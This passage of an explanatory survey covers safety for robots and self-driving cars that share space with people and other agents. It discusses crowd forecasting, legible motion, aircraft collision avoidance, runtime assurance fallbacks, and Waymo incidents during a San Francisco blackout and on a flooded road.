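A joint model forecasts everybody's paths together, including the robot's. Trautman's version starts with a separate forecast for each person, which gives a probability to every path that person might take. It then considers combinations of paths, one for each person and one for the robot, and reduces the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. A path on which the middle friend steps aside may be unlikely by itself, but a combination that includes it can be the most probable because nobody collides. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then recalculates.

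This lets the robot move but gives up the guarantee. The robot heads for a space that someone still occupies, because the model predicts that they will leave it.

### Lunchtime in the cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea in a university cafeteria. A robot about the size of a human torso, wearing a sun hat so that people would notice it, had to cross 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. The researchers collected 488 runs over about three months.

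A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. With separate forecasts, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe. With the full joint model, which also estimated where people were heading, 19% of 108 runs were unsafe. With a simpler joint model that lacked those estimates, 28% of 89 runs were unsafe. The planner with separate forecasts did much worse than this simpler model despite modelling each individual in more detail, which is good evidence that modelling the interaction mattered more.

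The planner with separate forecasts rarely froze outright. It looked for a way round the crowd and crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. A fourth planner only drove straight ahead and slowed for people. It was always safe, but it could not make progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Six people who steered the robot by remote control never needed an emergency stop in 85 runs.

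Trautman and colleagues point out that an operator walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd. That applied to every planner, so it is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but it may have made all the results better or worse. Even the best joint model needed an emergency stop in about one run in five, and above 0.8 people per square metre it failed consistently too. These results strongly support using joint models to get through crowds, but a hospital would still need something else to prevent collisions.

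### Misleading behaviour

Robots can also improve their forecasts during an encounter by learning what kind of agent they are facing. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that cannot tell whether someone crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway, an electric two-wheeler. Someone on foot crosses at up to 2 metres per second, and a rider at up to 8. If the person moves slowly for a while, the car becomes more confident that they are walking and stops allowing for the higher speed. The car can therefore be unprepared for a rider who starts slowly and then accelerates, whether or not the rider meant to mislead it.

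Hu and colleagues take a worst-case game like those used to calculate safe sets and add the car's beliefs (the probability it gives to each type) to the game's state. In this game, the other agent may do anything that fits a type to which the car currently gives a probability of at least 20%, so it can behave misleadingly but cannot suddenly act like a type that the car has almost ruled out. The solution accounts for how the car's beliefs will change as it sees more, so the car can drive less cautiously when a warning is certain to come in time.

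Each policy went through 1,000 simulated trials with an opponent that kept to the 20% limit, and another 1,000 with one that acted like types with probabilities as low as 5%.

| What the car guards against | Failures, limit kept | Failures, limit broken | Mean time, limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest type only | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Types now above 20% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Types above 20%, now and as beliefs change (Deception Game) | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
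| Every type, always | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

While the opponent kept to the limit, Deception Game was as safe as a policy that guarded against everything, and a quarter faster. When the opponent broke the limit, it was hardly safer than the policy that ignored future changes in belief. The 20% figure is a designer's judgement about how quickly the car can recognise what kind of opponent it faces, and the guarantee holds only if that judgement is right. The researchers solved this small version of the game on a grid, but they used neural networks for larger versions, which again loses the guarantee.

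### One encounter and a million

A 95% guarantee allows a fleet that has a million encounters about 50,000 in which somebody ends up outside the margin, though it may sound adequate for a single meeting in a corridor. The robots will not hit most of those people, who may well have moved away, but the guarantee can't be used to work out how many they will hit.

Even for one encounter, the 95% is an average over everyone the robot might meet. If one encounter in 20 involves a child, a margin that fails for every child and never for an adult still holds 95% of the time. Once the robot has detected a child, the figure no longer describes the risk. The maker could set a separate margin for children, but would need enough recordings of them.

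The 95% is also an average over the sets of recordings that the maker might have collected. Binny and Dixit use a standard formula for how much the real failure rate varies from one set to another. With 99 recordings, the rate averages 5% but has about one chance in 40 of being above 10%. This variation makes no difference to somebody who meets one robot once, because the 5% already includes the chance of an unlucky set. But every robot in a fleet uses the same margin, so the operator faces about one chance in 40 of more than 100,000 failures per million encounters. With 999 recordings, the rate would nearly always be between 3% and 7%.

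Reducing the failure rate itself takes far more data. To allow only one expected failure in a million encounters, the maker would need at least 999,999 recordings, all of people reacting to the current version of the software. With exactly that many, the margin would equal the largest prediction error in the recordings, which would probably keep the robot from moving in a busy corridor.

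## How can an agent be made predictable to others, and should it be?

While the medicine robot forecasts where a nurse will walk, the nurse is also predicting where the robot will go. A nurse who guesses wrong may step into its path or stop for no reason, which makes the robot's forecast less accurate. Designers can prevent some of these mistakes by changing how the robot moves.

### Reaching for one of two cups

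*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which are easy to confuse. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

Both definitions use a cost function C, which represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, such as path length. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer gives each path ξ a probability proportional to e^(−C[ξ]). The most predictable path to a goal is then the one with the lowest cost.

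For legibility, the observer reasons in the other direction. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for each goal G follows from Bayes' rule:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · e^(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / e^(−V_G(S)),

where V_G(q) is the lowest cost of getting from q to G. The legibility score of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with earlier moments counting for more.

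Suppose two cups stand 16 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. The robot wants the right-hand cup, but the observer initially considers both equally likely. C is the length of the path in centimetres. The observer's odds then depend only on how much closer the hand is to one cup than to the other.

If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, after moving 10 centimetres forward it is 30.6 centimetres from that cup and 31.6 from the other. The odds in favour of the right-hand cup are about e^1.03, or 2.8 to 1, so the observer is 74% sure. If the hand instead swings out until it is directly in front of the right-hand cup, the distances are 30 and 34 centimetres. The odds are then e^4, or 55 to 1, and the observer is 98% sure.

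But the second path is 2 centimetres longer, and an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only about 13% as likely as the straight one. Taking it therefore makes the robot more legible but less predictable. If there were only one cup on the table, the robot could reach straight for it, because the observer would have no other goal to rule out.

### Do people read the motion this way?

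Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants imagined the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the direct one 5.73 on a score that rewarded fast, correct answers. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

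Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation. For HERB, the direct path did not match expectations any better than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A designer therefore cannot calculate which motion is predictable without knowing what the observer believes about the robot.

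The model also has no limit on exaggeration, because the modelled observer becomes surer the further the hand swings to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people seven versions of the dot's path, each with a different limit on its cost. Legibility improved until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of a path with a limit of 320 were less confident than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was going for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost and make the path as legible as possible within that cap.

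Legible motion can also help someone who shares control of a robot, because it reveals which goal the robot has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), legible motion reduced users' effort by 27%, compared with 47% in simulation.

### Which side will it pass on?

People who meet a robot in a corridor already know it is going to the far end, so a clearer signal of its destination helps them little. They want to know which side it will take. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared signals of destination with signals of passing side in a hallway 2 metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth, meeting a slow robot head-on each time. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

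| What the robot's motion signals | Comfortable gap settled | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s before | 4.62 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s before | 5.05 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s before | 5.05 |
| The side the person seems to be leaving free | 1.16 s before | 5.66 |
| The side on which they are already starting to pass | 1.63 s before | 5.75 |

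The robot that chose a side at random followed the local convention only about half the time, yet its encounters still resolved about a second earlier than those of a robot that signalled nothing. This suggests that committing early to a side helps, even if that side goes against the convention. People preferred the robots that also adapted to them.

However, the timing measure does not show that people understood the robot. It depends on both parties' movements, so a robot that gets out of the way early improves the figure even if the person hasn't noticed, and the robots that signalled a side did do more of the avoiding. Participants also gave all five robots similar ratings for how quickly they could tell where the robot was heading. In a second study, 45 people did a listening task while walking. The two adaptive robots still settled the gap earlier than the one without signals, but people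 no longer rated them differently.

Cars can also signal through their motion, by braking earlier or harder than they need to. A planner in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) uses pronounced braking mainly when the gap is ambiguous, since pedestrians cross anyway if the gap is very large. Similarly, in the example of the two cups, the robot needs to exaggerate only because the goals are close together.

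A car's motion is a poor signal to pedestrians when the car is uncertain. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) found that pedestrians had trouble interpreting an uncertain car's irregular braking but understood explicit messages about its confidence. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, 24 people said they relied mainly on explicit signals from the car, and 3 said they relied on its motion alone. But a display that tells people to cross is safe only if the car then remains stopped.

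### Climb or descend

Two aircraft on a collision course have the same problem as two people meeting in a corridor, and may have less than half a minute to solve it. They miss each other if one climbs and the other descends, but may still collide if both climb.

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates when each will come closest. About 15 to 35 seconds before that moment, depending on altitude, it can issue a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend, or limits how fast they may do so.

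If both aircraft have the system, the first to detect the threat chooses a direction and sends the other a message that rules out the same choice. If both choose at once and pick the same direction, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. Exactly one aircraft reverses because the numbers are always different and both systems apply the same rule. This works even though the numbers have nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb.

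ACAS X, the successor developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, replaces most of the handwritten logic for choosing an advisory with a calculation. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally and the advisory already in force. Coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically carries a very large penalty. A much smaller penalty for alerts and changes to an advisory discourages needless alerts, which would teach crews to ignore the system.

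A computer works backwards from the closest approach and stores the expected penalty for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system estimates the probabilities of the states it might be in, uses them to average the stored penalties, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. If a message from the other aircraft rules out a direction, the system gives that direction a prohibitively high penalty.

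Good average performance does not prove that a collision-avoidance system is safe. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove from which positions and speeds a given advisory keeps two aircraft apart. They compared the results with a version of the ACAS X table and found states in which its advice conflicted with the theorem. The proof assumes that the pilot responds within a set time and at least as sharply as specified, and that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed constant.

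Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks for a version meant for drones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that one always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They also found an input for which another network violated a required property. These results don't establish that anyone follows the advice.

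### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens and noticed late that the two aircraft were on course to collide. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

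Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, just below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

Either the controller's instructions or those from TCAS could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed the same source. The controller meant to move one aircraft and leave the other at its altitude, and did not know that the Boeing was descending. TCAS had coordinated a climb for the Tupolev with a descent for the Boeing, but this bound only the two computers, not the crews flying the aircraft. The Boeing's crew could reasonably expect the Tupolev to climb, and the Tupolev's crew had no reason to expect the Boeing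 to leave its altitude.

German investigators found that the international rules on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known, because seventeen months before Überlingen two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. A later version of TCAS was also better at detecting that both aircraft are moving the same way and reversing one of the advisories.

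### Inferring an obstacle from a detour

Agents can sometimes learn about each other's constraints without exchanging messages. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), two robots carry furniture together, and only one knows about an obstacle. That robot's safety filter corrects its actions to avoid the obstacle, and the other robot infers where the obstacle is from the correction.

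In a simple case, the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the centre of an obstacle straight ahead. If D is the distance to that centre, the barrier function is h = D² − 0.25, and the filter lets h fall by at most half in each step. The teammate expects the robot to advance 1.5 metres, but it advances only 1 metre. The filter must have been holding it at the limit, so h is now exactly half what it was:

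D² − 0.25 = ½[(D + 1)² − 0.25].

The only positive solution is D = 2.5, so the obstacle's centre is 2.5 metres ahead of the robot's new position. In two dimensions, the direction of the filter's push also reveals the direction of the obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, for round obstacles like this one, a single observation is enough if the filter is active and the robot can accelerate in every relevant direction. When the robots must also stay in formation, the push may have two causes, and the method searches numerically for the best explanation.

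In 100 simulated runs with two or three obstacles, the method discovered 90% of the obstacles, and the robots averaged 0.1 collisions per run. When a plain rule against entering the forbidden circle replaced the barrier function, the same inference method discovered only 19%, and the robots averaged 5.6 collisions per run. Under the plain rule, the informed robot changed course so late that its teammate had often already hit the obstacle. The barrier function makes the informed robot react earlier, which warns its teammate sooner. In a test on two four-legged robots joined by a rope, the front robot avoided obstacles that only the rear one knew about.

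To make this inference, the observer must know the form of the filter, the size of the obstacle and, above all, what the robot would have done without the filter. A robot from another manufacturer might slow down because its battery is low, and the observer would infer an obstacle that isn't there. The team's safety proof relies mainly on spacing instead. Robots take turns acting on information only they have, and the robot whose turn it is stays far enough from the obstacle that any teammate in formation is also clear of it.

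### A car that always yields

Being predictable has a drawback if others can take advantage of it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analyses a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. The table below shows the game with invented payoffs, measured in seconds of lost time. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

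| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −10 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, 0 | −10, −10 |

There are two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Which one occurs depends on what the pedestrian expects. If the car fails to yield with probability q, crossing loses 1,000,000q seconds on average and waiting loses 10. The pedestrian should therefore cross whenever q is below 1 in 100,000.

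A pedestrian should wait if human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, but should cross if a driverless car fails only once in 10 million. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports the same pattern in Millard-Ball's model, where the pedestrian gives way to a conventional car but crosses ahead of a self-driving one. A self-driving car that meets 30 pedestrians who cross ahead of it on one trip loses five minutes.

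Some people already take advantage of cautious cars. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that a man in San Francisco punched at the windows of a Waymo taxi for six minutes while three passengers sat inside. The car drove off only when he had moved far enough away. This differs from the crossing game because the attacker wanted to stop the car, but the attack relied on the same certainty that the car would not move.

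Waymo has made its cars more forceful. A product director told The Wall Street Journal (*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the cars needed to be "confidently assertive" for the service to grow in San Francisco, because passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian was surprised when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. The change shows that too much caution has drawbacks, although the company's stated reason was traffic flow rather than pedestrians who exploit its cars.

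Soni and Fox (2026) argue in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that cars should not always yield. In their model, the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but always keeps some chance of not yielding. They suggest that the car could threaten to come uncomfortably close instead of threatening to collide, since people dislike that too.

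Soni and Fox tested the model on 27 people, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps. The pedestrians won 57% of the encounters in which there was a conflict. They yielded more often as the vehicle got closer, much as the model predicts, but the best fit implied that they valued avoiding a "crash" at only 3 seconds of their time. Someone who feared a real collision would give up far more time to avoid it. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show that one that might not yield would deter people from stepping out.

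In the crossing game, a car that doesn't yield in slightly more than 1 in 100,000 encounters would deter any pedestrian who knows the odds and calculates correctly. But small children don't calculate, and some adults are drunk or looking at their phones. If 10 million people stepped out anyway, a fleet following this policy would deliberately drive into about 100 of them. No one could reasonably defend that in a safety case. Threatening to pass close without hitting anyone is less objectionable, but it still reduces the margin that protects people when the car's forecast is wrong.

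A city can change the pedestrian's payoffs instead. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. If police caught one offender in 50, a fine worth 500 seconds of the offender's time would, on average, cancel the 10 seconds gained by crossing. Millard-Ball also suggests that cities could welcome the pedestrians' advantage and give them more of the street. The payoffs show who loses time but do not establish that cars should go first.

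### Guards that vary their rounds

The argument for unpredictability is stronger when the other agent is an opponent. A hospital robot can guard either the pharmacy, which has $6,000 of drugs, or a storeroom, which has $4,000 of equipment. A thief gets nothing from the room the robot is guarding.

If the robot always guards the pharmacy, the thief takes $4,000 from the store. Alternating between the rooms is worse, because a thief who has learned the pattern takes $6,000 one night and $4,000 the next. But if the robot guards the pharmacy on a random 60% of nights, the thief gets only $2,400 on average from either the pharmacy (40% of $6,000) or the store (60% of $4,000).

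The hospital could safely publish the 60% figure, since knowing it doesn't help the thief. It only has to keep tonight's choice secret. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this idea in 2007, when a program called ARMOR started to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols.

### What should others be able to predict?

The guard robot can hide which room it will visit and still let everyone know its top speed, how soon it can stop, and that it will give way to a stretcher. Other agents need these limits and commitments to plan safely, but they rarely need to know the robot's route or departure time.

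An agent's choice becomes a commitment once someone else has to act on it. The medicine robot may choose either side of an empty corridor, but when the laundry robot approaches, the medicine robot should pick a side early, show which one and keep to it. Similarly, an aircraft that has told another it will climb should do so.

Soni and Fox would object to the commitment to give way because people exploit it. This is a real problem, but fines and street design can reduce it without making a car less safe for someone who steps out by mistake. Dragan and Srinivasa's work suggests a different exception. Someone clearing a table with a robot needs to know which cup it is reaching for, even though that is a particular choice, so they can reach for the other one.

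Nguyen and colleagues' robots have to be even more predictable to each other. A robot can infer a hidden obstacle only by comparing what a teammate does with what that teammate would have done without the obstacle, so the robots must be able to predict even each other's routine movements. Outsiders don't need to predict these movements, and a thief watching the guard robot certainly shouldn't be able to predict where it will go.

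## What happens when the assumptions behind a guarantee fail?

A guarantee of the form "if φ then ψ" establishes nothing about ψ when φ is false. In practice, though, a slightly inaccurate sensor does less harm than one that has stopped working, and engineers can often calculate how much protection remains. For larger failures, they give the system a fallback, a simple action such as stopping, for when it can no longer rely on its normal controller. But fallbacks also depend on assumptions, some of which hold for one agent but fail when there are a thousand.

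### Small errors

In the single-lane corridor, the safety filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where h is the gap between the robots minus 1 metre. Suppose some disturbance breaks this condition, but never by more than ε:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε.

Because ε/α is constant, we can rewrite this as

d(h + ε/α)/dt ≥ −α(h + ε/α).

This is the original condition with h + ε/α in place of h. So if the robots start in the safe set, h + ε/α stays at or above zero, which means h never falls below −ε/α. Under a bounded disturbance, the set of states the system can reach grows by a bounded amount, and that amount shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. Control theorists call this input-to-state safety, and Gadipudi and colleagues' bound on imitation errors is an example.

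For example, suppose α is 1 per second and the sensor overestimates the gap by up to 0.2 metres. The filter then allows a closing speed of up to h + 0.2, so h never falls below −0.2, and the robots stay at least 0.8 metres apart instead of 1.

The designer can recover the lost 0.2 metres by subtracting 0.2 from every reading, which makes the robots slow down earlier. Raising α would not help, because the filter would still use the wrong distance. If the wheels instead make the robots approach each other faster than the filter permits, raising α does help, and doubling it halves the lost distance.

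Some failures have no useful bound. If the sensor misses the other robot and reports 30 metres of clear corridor when the gap is 2 metres, the error is 28 metres and the theorem gives no protection. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) warns that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for some of this difference by building uncertainty into the model, but they still have to decide how much uncertainty to include.

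### An untrusted controller and a trusted fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. Then a system that engineers had added to the jets less than two years earlier detected that a crash was coming, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

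Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce runtime assurance, which checks and corrects a system while it is operating. It combines a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a verified fallback controller, a monitor and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The primary controller in the F-16 was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three versions of the method. The simplest, called model predictive shielding, repeats these steps many times a second:

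1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the system followed the primary controller until the next check and then switched to the fallback.
3. If the system would stay safe throughout and end in a state where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely, the primary controller continues.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over now.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the system enters the losing set, where no fallback can prevent harm. Suppose the medicine robot is heading for a parked linen cage at 1 metre per second, needs 0.7 metres to stop and runs a check every 0.1 seconds. It travels 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor lets it continue only if the cage is at least 0.8 metres away. At 0.75 metres the robot brakes, and it stops 5 centimetres short of the cage. A monitor that waited for the distance to fall below 0.7 metres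 might measure 0.72 at one check and 0.62 at the next, when it would be too late to stop before hitting the cage.

Under this rule, the robot always has a working fallback. The monitor lets the primary controller continue only after establishing that braking will succeed from wherever the robot is at the next check. If that check fails, the robot carries out the braking plan that passed the previous check.

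The proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can retrain the controller as often as they like without redoing the proof. This removes much of the difficulty with agents that learn. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and regard runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

The main criticism in Kim and colleagues' review is that these filters intervene too early, because they test whether the fallback would be safe, even though the primary controller's plan may be safe without it. Suppose the medicine robot plans to turn through a doorway just before the linen cage. At 0.75 metres from the cage, it can no longer continue for 0.1 seconds and then stop in a straight line without hitting it, so model predictive shielding makes the robot brake, even though it was about to turn.

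A method called gatekeeper also checks whether switching later would be safe. Here, the robot could complete the turn and then brake safely in the next room, so gatekeeper lets it continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the primary controller run in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. However, for part of the approach to the doorway, the robot can no longer stop in time, so its safety depends on the turn going as predicted. If a nurse shuts the door during that stretch, the robot could hit it, whereas model predictive shielding would have braked while the robot could still stop.

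Both methods also need a state in which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Standing still beside a linen cage is safe, but standing still in front of the laundry robot is safe only if the laundry robot also stops. The fallback therefore relies on the same assumption about other agents as the robot's ordinary braking.

### What a proof about stopping covers

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a fallback for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting a robot's parts, but its navigation programs have no formal guarantees. The researchers added a small decision-making program whose only rule is to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

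They used a model checker to prove that whenever this program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. Their tool could not express deadlines, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". This turned a safety property into a liveness property, which a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy. Like other proofs about agents' decisions, the proof also starts from the program's beliefs and leaves out the sensor data.

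A second proof shows that the component relaying commands to the wheels sends only a speed of zero while a stop request is in force, and otherwise passes on the navigation software's commands unchanged. The proof applies to a model of the component written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but the robot runs a version written in Python.

Neither proof shows that 5 centimetres is enough. With the same brakes and reaction time as the corridor robots, a robot could stop in that distance only if it was moving slower than about 0.17 metres per second. Tests provide some of the missing evidence. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the fallback triggered so often that they adjusted the navigation software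 to keep its paths away from obstacles, but the fallback still triggered several times afterwards.

The navigation software and the fallback shared a laser scanner and a computer in this prototype, although the researchers want to separate them eventually. Until then, if the scanner misses a barrel, both systems fail together.

Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping does not automatically make a robot safe, particularly near a hazard. Radiation may ruin a robot that halts beside a leaking container in a place where nobody can fetch it. They call for a fuller safety argument that defines which states are safe and how the robot recovers. The override also blocks every command, including one to back away, so a robot that stops 4 centimetres from a fixed barrel would probably stay there until somebody helped.

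### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's cars got through the early part of the blackout without much trouble, but that their requests for help piled up as it continued into the evening. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals that day, and that a spike in requests had created a backlog.

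More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo suspended the service that evening.

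Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car if a remote operator is free and other traffic can get round the car while it waits. Both assumptions usually hold, because cars tend to get into difficulty for unrelated reasons. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. If each car needed help 1% of the time, independently of the rest, about 30 would need it at any moment and almost never more than 50.

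The power cut gave the cars the same problem at the same time. If 1,500 cars request help from 70 operators at once, each operator has more than 21 requests. If each request takes a minute, the last car waits over 20 minutes, and a car that gets an answer may soon reach another dark signal. The waiting cars obstruct everyone else, much as one parked robot brought all the others to a standstill in Southey's simulation of traffic laws. Each car did what its designers intended, and few were in danger of hitting something.

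The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Fortune that the stalling of Waymo's robotaxis during the December power outage was an "operational management failure", and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The line between management and software is not so clear, since the software determined when cars requested help, and Waymo changed it afterwards. Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals don't need to request help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

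That removes the queue, but also a check that Waymo had added out of caution. The company told city supervisors that the 7,000 crossings had passed without incident. By the rule of three, this suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. But remote workers confirmed some of those crossings, so the figure does not show how well the cars do alone.

Since 1 July 2026, California law has also required operators of driverless cars to connect emergency crews who call the hotline to a person within 30 seconds. Three days after the law took effect, Waymo's cars were involved in another traffic breakdown, and a city supervisor sent the company a letter of inquiry about it, KQED reports.

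### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

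A flooded road is outside any sensible operational design domain for a self-driving taxi. The car detected the problem but did not reach a safe state, as it should have under the University of York's guidance.

As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the cars' domain the same day, changing their maps and adding weather restrictions to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This replaces the assumption that the car will respond correctly to deep water with the assumption that somebody can predict where the water will be. A month later, two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026).

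Stopping is the right fallback only before the car enters the water, and even then a car that stops abruptly on a fast road at night may be hit from behind. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of fallback states for different kinds of failure. For example, a car might drive slowly to a side street if it loses one camera, but it can only brake if it loses its steering.

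### Writing the assumptions down

In a safety case, the structured argument that Waymo uses to approve its releases, a developer also records what each claim depends on. For the medicine robot, one claim might be that it never hits another robot. This claim depends on every other robot braking at 1 metre per second squared or more, and the evidence for that assumption might be the other manufacturers' test results.

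UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and asks developers to measure whether the claims in that case remain true in use. The medicine robot could log how sharply each robot it meets brakes. If one manages only 0.8, the medicine robot's maker learns that the assumption is false, perhaps before anyone gets hurt.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the design is inadequate for the situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. The flooded road fits this standard well, because the car's sensors worked but its response was wrong. Flooding was probably a known hazard, since Waymo's filing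 describes the restrictions it imposed that day as "additional".

Measurements that give warning before a crash would help. A European Commission paper from October 2026 reports tests of some on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The best was the distance to the vehicle in front, which would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the recordings are of human drivers, so they may not show what precedes a driverless car's crashes.

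An independent body then has to assess all this. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as that body's decision that a system complies with regulations, and stresses that the decision is more legal than scientific. Standards tell developers how to show that they comply. The paper reports that most standards said little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, and that no program could turn a written standard into a formula for a model checker.

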